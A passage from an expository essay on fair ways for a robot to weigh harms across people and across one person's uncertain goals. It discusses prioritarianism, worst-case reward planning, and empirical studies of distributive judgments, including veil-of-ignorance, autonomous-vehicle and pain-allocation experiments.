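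The order of averaging and capping gains also matters. Suppose Ana's value was 3 under either goal before the robot acted. The formula of Alamdari and colleagues caps each value function before averaging, so leaving the workbench gives her a capped average of 1.5, an expected loss of 1.5. If the robot averaged her two values first and then capped the result, she would have no loss. The capped formula therefore treats Ana's two possible goals as it would treat two people.

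### May one goal's gain offset another's loss?

The numbers in the storage example could also describe a building with one occupant, who is equally likely to have any of four goals. Plan 1 would then give her the smallest expected loss, so the robot has good reason to choose it for her. With four occupants, the robot's arithmetic is the same, but Cem loses 7 points for certain.

Harsanyi's argument from an equal chance of being anyone gives the same result for both buildings, since an observer who might be any of four people faces the same gamble as one person who might have any of four goals. Parfit (2012) replies in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the argument's premises are too close to its conclusion. We should expect a roughly utilitarian answer if we ask what a self-interested person would choose behind a veil of ignorance that makes her impartial.

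Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that choosing between one person's possible outcomes is morally different from choosing between the outcomes of different people. In their example, a person has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment or a slight one. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and the other would cure the slight one. She must choose before she knows which impairment she will have, and she is indifferent between the treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger who chooses for her can reasonably be indifferent too. But they think that if half of a group will develop the very severe impairment and the other half the slight one, the stranger should treat the very severe one, because a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another. They argue mainly against prioritarianism,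 which favours treating the very severe impairment in both cases.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) give a version with numbers in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*. Albert and Bob have poor sight, and each has a utility of 0.8. If a stranger does nothing, there is a 50% chance of a gain to 1 and a 50% chance of a smaller loss, say 0.1. In one case, Albert could either gain or lose. In the other, Bob could only gain and Albert could only lose.

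| | Albert's average | Bob's average | Lowest average | Average of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, Albert faces both | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Do nothing, Bob faces the gain and Albert the loss | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Intervene | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that some losses are small enough to justify doing nothing when Albert could also gain, but not when only Bob could. The last two columns show the two possible orders of the steps. Averaging within each person first distinguishes the cases. It permits doing nothing when Albert faces both possibilities, and leximin would prefer doing nothing, but it requires the stranger to intervene when only Bob could gain. Taking the minimum first gives 0.75 in both cases, because either way one person ends up at 0.8 and the other at 1 or 0.7.

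### Answers to the separateness argument

Parfit replies with a case in which one of two people, Tom and Ted, is very badly off and the other very well off, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the badly off person from 10 to 20 or the well-off person from 80 to 91. Otsuka thinks we should help the badly off person. Now suppose that only Tom is affected and that he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. If we leave aside how he compares with everyone else, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it reasonable to choose the larger expected benefit. But Parfit points out that Tom's own prospects are the same in both cases. If the larger expected benefit doesn't answer Tom's complaint when Ted is also affected, it is hard to see why it should when only Tom is.

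Averaging within each person first also causes a problem in this case. Helping whoever is badly off gives Tom and Ted an average of 50 each, while helping whoever is well off gives them 50.5 each. The robot would therefore help the well-off person, although it knows that this leaves someone at 10. If it took the minimum first, it would compare 20 with 10 and help the badly off person. With Tom alone, it would compare 50 with 50.5 and choose the larger expected benefit. Taking the minimum first gives Otsuka and Voorhoeve's answers here but not in the case of Albert and Bob, while averaging first does the reverse.

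Otsuka and Voorhoeve do give some weight to whether people know their fates. In *Reply to Crisp*, they say that while nobody knows who will develop which impairment, a stranger can justify to each person treating the slight impairment, because doing so maximizes that person's expected utility. The stranger can't give this justification to people already known to be developing the very severe impairment. In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off …* (2018), Otsuka argues that justifiability to each individual matters, but so does the goodness of a distribution regardless of who is in which place.

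Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, questions the judgment about the single patient. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey evidence for their judgment about the group, but for the single patient they cite research in which people rated medical conditions that they or others might suffer. Porter doubts that such ratings show which treatment people would think morally right for the patient. He finds it quite natural to protect her from the very severe impairment even if she is indifferent between the treatments. He also denies that we must use a justification just because it is available. For example, a judge could give a murderer who deserves ten years in prison an even chance of fifteen years or immediate release. This gamble would lower her expected sentence to 7.5 years, and she alone would face either outcome, but someone who believes in deserved punishment would not offer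 it.

These philosophers mostly discuss people whose fates are uncertain, which makes their arguments harder to apply to a robot that is unsure about Ana's goal. The patient doesn't know which impairment she will have, so she faces a real gamble and can say which gambles she would accept. Ana already knows whether she wants to dance, and only the robot is uncertain. If she does want to dance and the robot leaves the workbench there, she can object that she never stood to gain from it. Her preferences also don't settle how 8 points for a furniture maker compare with 8 points for a dancer. Averaging over her possible goals therefore requires a common scale, just as adding up different people's welfare does.

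Sometimes it is uncertain whom a robot's actions will affect, for instance when either of two people might move into an empty room. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien, 2026) discusses a more extreme case from Otsuka, in which only one of two possible people will ever exist. Prioritarianism can account for the common intuition about that case, while egalitarianism at first seems unable to.

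### Planning for one person's worst goal

Even with a single person, a designer may not want a robot to act on the average of that person's possible goals. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study a robot whose designer has written a reward function and tested it on maps with grass and dirt. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which the designer forgot about. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It gives a possible true reward a high probability if the behavior that the written reward produces on the test maps also scores well under that possible reward. Those maps contain no lava, so the robot can't learn from them whether the designer minds lava.

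Maximizing the average over these possible rewards is the same as planning with their mean, so the robot would ignore how uncertain it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result across the sample. The robot can apply the worst case to the whole route or separately at each step.

Suppose a path crosses a flower bed and then a lawn. Under one possible reward, the robot loses 5 points for crossing the flowers and none for the lawn. Under another, it loses 5 for the lawn and none for the flowers. The whole path therefore loses 5 points under either reward. But if the robot assumes the worst case at each step, it counts a loss of 10 and takes a detour that loses 7. In an initial comparison, using the worst case at each step was nonetheless much more robust than using the worst case for the whole route.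 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the step-by-step version only needs, for each kind of terrain, one sampled reward that penalizes it, while the whole-route version needs a single sample that gets every kind right.

Either version needs a common reference point. In the workbench example, the worst case for Ana alone is 0 if the workbench stays and 2.5 if it is removed. But her two value functions may each contain an arbitrary constant, so the designer must choose one outcome to count as zero under both.

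| What counts as zero | Worst case if the workbench stays | Worst case if it goes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room without the workbench | −2.5 | 0 | Remove it |
| The room with the workbench | 0 | −5.5 | Leave it |

The option set to zero is chosen unless the other is better under every possible goal. The average doesn't have this problem, because leaving the workbench is 1.5 points better for Ana on average whichever option is set to zero.

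Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the initial state counts as zero. If the average features of the test maps count as zero, it tries to behave as it did on those maps. The third method compares a route with all the others available under the same reward. Using the average features worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to the old ones, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In the main experiment, the robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, though the problem was much harder when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier.

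A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists the same options for cautious planning: the worst case per state or per route, or a comparison with baseline features. The worst-case formula for the considerate agent has no reference point, so an arbitrary constant in one candidate value function can determine which candidate is the minimum.

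### One rule within persons and another between them

A designer can keep the two questions apart by calculating one number for each person before comparing people:

Uᵢ(s′) = the average of person i's possible values over the worst fraction q of their probability;

F(s′) = W( U₁(s′), …, Uₙ(s′) ).

W can be the sum, the minimum, generalized Gini welfare or another rule. The fraction q controls how cautious the formula is about one person's possible goals. With q = 1, Uᵢ is the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst case as q approaches 0. If q is below 1, a person's candidate goals need a common reference point as well as a common scale. With q = 1 and the minimum for W, the formula gives the expected return of the worst-off person, an option Alamdari and colleagues suggest.

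Each person now counts once, no matter how many candidate goals the program lists for them, and splitting a goal into identical variants doesn't change the result. The robot fills Cem's workshop because of the 1 percent chance that Ana needs the shared room only if q is below 1.5 percent. In the workbench example, the robot leaves the workbench if q is above about 0.73.

Some caution within persons also helps in Parfit's case. If q is below about 0.95, the robot helps whichever of Tom and Ted is badly off. But it would then also choose the smaller expected benefit for Tom alone, which Parfit recommends but Otsuka and Voorhoeve do not. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses each person's probabilities separately, which leaves out the fact that exactly one of the two is badly off. To include that fact, the robot would have to apply W to every combination of people's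 goals before averaging. With four people and ten goals each, that means 10,000 combinations instead of 40 value functions.

The designer also has to make sure that each i is one person. Alamdari and colleagues (2024) let i stand for a subgroup as well, and suggest that its members could vote on a shared value function. Suppose the designer treats Ana, Ben and Cem as one subgroup because they share a room. If the robot averages their values, the subgroup's level is 7.7 under Plan 1 and 7 under Plan 3, while Dee is at 4 under both. Leximin then picks Plan 1 instead of Plan 3. A vote between those two plans would also pick Plan 1, because Ana and Ben would outvote Cem, and the robot would fill his workshop.

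## What people judge to be a fair distribution of harm

If the people in the storage example vote after seeing the plans, Ana, Ben and Dee outvote Cem. To get less self-interested answers, researchers have either kept people from knowing which position they will have or asked people who aren't affected. They have asked people to divide trees, drinks, pain and the risk of a crash, and the rule that best describes the answers varies with the task.

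### A principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. Participants also chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either collect trees for whoever was most disadvantaged at the start or collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field they had, as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, while a control group chose afterwards.

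In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. The two largest studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, found smaller odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people who choose a principle from 40 percent to about 63 percent.

After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept that principle even though it would now cost them money, compared with 30 percent of those in the control group who had made the same choice. The control group's low figure is unsurprising, because these participants had known their field was poor when they chose the principle that favoured poor fields. Among participants who had chosen the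 largest harvest and would now lose by it, only 29 percent behind the veil and 33 percent in the control group kept their choice.

Most people behind the veil chose a principle that resembles maximin on levels, except that it helps whoever was worst off before the AI acted rather than whoever is worst off afterwards. In the harvesting game, the same people are worst off before and after. In the storage example, Dee is worst off at the start and stays at 4 under both Plan 1 and Plan 3, so a robot that looked after only Dee would have no reason to avoid filling Cem's workshop.

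Rawls expected people behind the veil to put the worst-off first, and Harsanyi expected them to maximize the total. These results fit Rawls's prediction better, but fear of a bad outcome for oneself doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's own explanations accounted for 51.2 percent. But participants wrote those explanations after choosing, so some may have used fairness to justify a choice made for another reason. The veil also had an effect in the fourth study, which concern for the other three harvesters' welfare can hardly explain, because participants knew they were computer programs.

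### Drinks for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people in the United States which of four drinks a hotel manager should serve to two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each drink and made 20 such choices. In one of the sets, every drink was the best by a different standard:

| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
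|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less satisfied guest | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| More satisfied guest | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Standard that favours it | Equality | Maximin | Sum rule | Highest single value |

The Nash product also favours Drink 3 when both disagreement points are zero. The product is 44 for Drink 3 and 40 for Drink 2. Gates and colleagues didn't test this rule.

The researchers measured how much more closely people's choices followed each standard than random choices would. Maximin scored highest at 19.7, followed by the sum at 11.2 and equality at 10.9. Because the standards often lead to the same choice, the researchers also fitted a model that estimates how much each contributes. When they pooled all the participants in a condition, the model gave all the weight to maximin. The result was the same when the manager was a robot, and it made no difference whether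 the guests were friends or strangers.

In a fifth condition, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, and the model's weights were 0.52 on maximin and 0.48 on the sum. Not knowing their position moved people towards the sum here, whereas in the harvesting game it moved them towards helping the worst-off. The two findings are compatible because Weidinger and colleagues compared people who didn't know their position with people who knew what they stood to gain, while Gates and colleagues compared them with people who had nothing to gain. Each condition had only about 35 participants, so the weights are rough estimates.

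In later experiments, participants served the same two guests two or three drinks. They considered the whole series instead of each drink separately, and maximin described their choices well when applied to the total each guest had received. These choices fit a fixed baseline or a record of past losses better than a baseline that resets each time, although the experiments involved only gains, not losses.

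### Lives and risks on the road

Surveys about self-driving cars have more often asked about harm. The best known is the Moral Machine experiment (2018), in which people judged hypothetical crashes online. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four similar experiments in which participants were asked to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, though the risk of injury to each side affected their choices.

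A preference for saving more lives is consistent with both the sum rule and leximin. If five people die in one outcome and one in the other, the largest loss is a death either way. The second-largest loss is a death in the first outcome and nothing in the second, so leximin also saves the five. To distinguish the two rules, a study has to vary the size or probability of each person's loss.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, varied the likelihood of a collision. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles. Each participant saw one traffic situation and chose the car's position between the vehicles in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely, but it would kill everyone involved. Driving exactly in the middle minimized the overall chance of a collision, and moving towards one vehicle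 made a collision with it more likely.

Suppose there are five people in the left car and one in the right, and that the chance of hitting each car, per million trips, is as follows:

| | Middle | Further right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the left car | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of hitting the right car | 10 | 20 |
| Expected deaths, empty self-driving car | 60 | 45 |
| Largest risk to one person, empty self-driving car | 10 | 20 |
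| Expected deaths, one passenger in the self-driving car | 80 | 70 |
| Largest risk to one person, one passenger in the self-driving car | 20 | 25 |

The sum rule moves the car to the right, and maximin on individual risk keeps it in the middle. Participants moved it away from the vehicle with more passengers. Each increase of 1 in the ratio of passengers between the two vehicles shifted an empty car by about 2.2 steps, so it was roughly nine steps further from the fuller vehicle with five passengers against one than with one against one.

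Participants' answers fit the sum rule in direction but might not in distance. If the chance of hitting a vehicle rises exponentially as the car gets closer, a power mean of people's risks with an exponent of 2 moves an empty car half as far from the middle as the sum does. Participants saw the risks only as red bars, so we can't tell from their answers which exponent they would accept, though the answers do count against strict maximin.

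Participants who imagined riding in the self-driving car placed it in much the same position, even though that position raised their own risk. In earlier studies of unavoidable crashes, people approved of cars that save the greater number but preferred to ride in one that protects its passengers whatever happens to others. Krügel and Uhl ran a follow-up to test whether people had misunderstood the task, and 92 percent of 108 participants correctly answered that the middle was safest for them. However, participants only imagined the risk, which was small, and Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating the study with participants who lose money when their car crashes.

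When a cyclist rode on one side and a car with one passenger drove on the other, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, though the difference was only marginally significant. The cyclist's fragility can't explain the difference, because a collision killed everyone in every case. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve more room because they endanger others less. None of the rules for combining losses uses information about who created the danger, so a designer who agrees with Krügel and Uhl would have to add that information separately.

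### A car that combines several rules

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner for self-driving cars that generates many possible paths at each time step. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects the probability of a serious injury, estimated from US crash data using the speeds, masses and angle of the vehicles. This puts everyone's harm on the same scale. The planner ignores people's age and gender.

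It then rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available, and scores the rest for risk, comfort and progress. The risk score is a weighted sum of several terms:

- total risk: the average risk across all road users, which is the sum rule divided by the number of people;
- equality: the average gap in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs;
- maximin: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1;
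- responsibility: a reduction in the weight of a road user's risk if she helped to create it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

The maximin term works like taking the worst case over Ana's possible goals, so a one-in-a-million possibility can determine the plan. The exponent γ is meant to limit this effect. With γ = 2, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.25, but its probability still makes no difference.

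We can score the storage plans with the first three terms by replacing risks and harms with people's losses and setting γ to 1. A lower score is better.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Average gap between two people | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Largest loss | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 12.25 | 4 | 6.75 |

The robot lines the corridor, as it does under maximin on losses. But with equal weights, the score can also favour leveling down. If Plan 3 also took 1 point from Dee and helped nobody, the average loss would rise by 0.25 and the average gap would fall by 0.5, so the total would improve from 6.75 to 6.5. With any number of people, harming whoever has lost least improves the score when equality has more than half the weight of total risk. On the road, the car could then improve its score by endangering the safest person. A designer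 can avoid this by giving equality at most half the weight of total risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared the 100 highest risks in each group of road users under their planner, a selfish planner that minimizes only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that doesn't consider risk. Their planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did and lowered the risks to everyone else, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Other road users gained more than the car's occupants lost. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk, because a collision does them more harm.

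The simulated accidents gave less clear results. The total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the authors attribute to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of accidents. They also left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

The simulations show that a car that takes other people's risk into account can protect them while leaving its own occupants only slightly worse off. They can't show which rule achieved this, because the researchers never ran the planner with the sum, equality or maximin rule alone. A car using only the sum rule might have protected cyclists just as well. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights on these rules to a future social consensus and plan to ask road users about them.

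*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) also takes responsibility into account. It argues that road users should in principle share risk equally, but that those who bring more risk into traffic may have to bear more of it. In a side-effect penalty, this would be like applying a caring coefficient below 1 to a bystander who had caused the problem herself.

### Sharing out pain

In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a choice much like the one between filling Cem's workshop and lining the corridor. They asked 68 volunteers in South Korea to assign a cold-pressor test, in which a person holds a hand in painfully cold water, either to one person or to every member of a group of three or four. The one person's time in the water would always be at least as long as each group member's, but never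 longer than the group's total. If the options were 60 seconds for one person and 20 seconds for each of four, for example, the test would go to the one person under the sum rule and to the group under maximin on losses. The researchers led participants to believe that one of their decisions might be carried out.

Participants picked the group to bear the harm in 59 percent of trials and, on average, assigned it about 68 more seconds in total than the single person. They picked the group more often as the single person's share rose. This supports giving extra weight to large losses, but the choices were far from strict maximin, which would never pick the single person when she faced more seconds than each member of the group.

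Zoh and colleagues fitted a model to these choices, with a weight of 0.95 on the difference between the largest individual harms and only 0.05 on the difference between the totals. The model also included a threshold for how much more one person may acceptably bear than the others. This threshold varied widely among participants and was nearly unrelated to how much weight they put on the worst-off. It may explain why people who care mostly about the largest loss still choose the single victim so often, since they would object only when her extra burden exceeds the threshold. Someone with a threshold would let the robot fill Cem's workshop if his extra 5 points fell below it. None of the rules compared so far has such a threshold, although a limit on each person's loss comes close.

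The experiment also tested whether people avoid causing harm themselves. Each choice appeared three times: once with no default, once with the harm going to the single person unless the participant acted, and once with it going to the group unless the participant acted. Participants picked the group more often when it was the default, but they showed no general tendency to leave the default alone. Zoh and colleagues suggest that earlier dilemmas, where saving several people meant actively harming one, may not have separated a reluctance to act from a wish to protect the worst-off. The result counts against relying on a baseline of inaction, since participants responded mostly to who would be hurt and how badly.

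The results come from one country, mostly from people in their twenties, and the researchers did not set the sample size in advance. They recommend a larger replication.

### The lowest amount or the widest gap

When people choose an equal division, they may be trying to raise the lowest amount or to narrow the gaps. These aims often lead to the same plan, but in the storage example they can lead to different ones. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest*, a 2021 experiment, separated the two aims by asking people to divide resources among others and tracking their mouse movements as they decided. Participants rejected the option with the largest total 73.2 percent of the time. A model based on the total and the lowest amount explained their choices better than one based on the average and the variance. The lowest amount also affected the path of the mouse more strongly.

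This fits the drinks experiment, where maximin described people's choices better than equality did. Drink 1 is the most equal option, but it leaves both guests worse off than Drink 2. Neither result is evidence that most people want a robot to take something from Dee just to make everyone's losses more equal.

More people seem to pay attention to the lowest payoff than are willing to follow maximin. Kameda and co-authors (2016) had people distribute payoffs among three others and also choose lotteries for themselves. *Economics of the community mechanism* reports that participants who used maximin for others often chose the lottery with the best worst case, while those who preferred the largest total chose riskier lotteries. But even people who did not choose maximin tended to look at the lowest payoff in both tasks. Someone may therefore look first at what Plan 1 does to Cem and still choose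 that plan. A designer who inferred the rule from what people look at would overestimate support for maximin.

The experiments used different amounts, groups and options, so the 73.2 percent and the 59 percent in the pain experiment may not show that people protect the worst-off less when they divide losses than when they divide gains. For example, if the single person had faced only slightly more pain than the others, choosing her would have been easier than accepting a very low payoff for somebody.

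### Wording, personal stakes and starting points

In their fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B". Bar charts still showed participants who would get what, but the veil no longer had a significant effect on their choices. With 196 usable participants, the study could have missed a smaller effect, but the first study found a large one with 209. Some of the earlier support for helping the worst-off may therefore have come from the word "disadvantaged".

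Even unrelated sayings may affect which distribution people choose. In *Maxims nudge equitable or efficient choices in a Trade-Off Game*, a 2020 experiment, people chose between giving three players 15 units of money each and giving them 12, 15 and 23. Maximin picks the equal division, while the sum rule and the Nash product pick the other, which totals 50 instead of 45. Before choosing, participants saw maxims praising either fairness or efficiency, and as the title indicates, these nudged their choices. A robot's designer who asks residents about storage plans could similarly get different answers depending on whether she describes Plan 1 as "the least total disruption" or as "putting everything on Cem".

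People's own stakes also have a large effect on how they divide payoffs. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had participants choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points with a stranger. Most put some positive weight on the stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what earlier models assume. These results suggest that Ana's answer about the corridor will depend heavily on whether she uses it, but they don't show what rule people would use to divide losses among bystanders, because each choice involved only the participant and one other person.

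Most of these tasks also can't separate people's losses from the levels they end up at. The two guests start with nothing, so what each gains is also their final level. The people who might undergo the cold-water test start out equal as far as participants know, so whoever loses most also ends up lowest. Neither task includes someone who, like Dee, starts lower than the others. The harvesting game does have unequal starting positions, and many participants paid attention to them, but the AI in that game could only help. The participants' choices therefore don't show that they would let Ana, Ben and Cem lose 3 points each to save Dee from losing 2.

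Researchers also present everyone's outcomes to participants on a common scale, such as trees, seconds, deaths or points of enjoyment. Learned value functions don't come with a common scale. Someone who prefers 20 seconds of pain for four people to 60 seconds for one hasn't judged how Cem's lost workshop compares with Ana's longer walk.

Even a clear and stable preference for a rule would not justify it. Weidinger and colleagues write that evidence like theirs "cannot conclusively settle the question", though it can inform the answer. If most people would fill Cem's workshop, he can still ask why, and convenience would be a poor reason.

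Krügel and Uhl give more authority to such judgments. They suggest a driving algorithm could be trained on the views of the citizens it affects, partly because people form these views before they know who will be in danger. But the designer then has to combine people's judgments instead of their losses. Suppose 60 people want the car 20 steps from the middle and 40 want it in the middle. Averaging their answers puts it 12 steps from the middle, a majority vote puts it at 20, and minimizing the largest gap between the car's position and anyone's answer puts it at 10.
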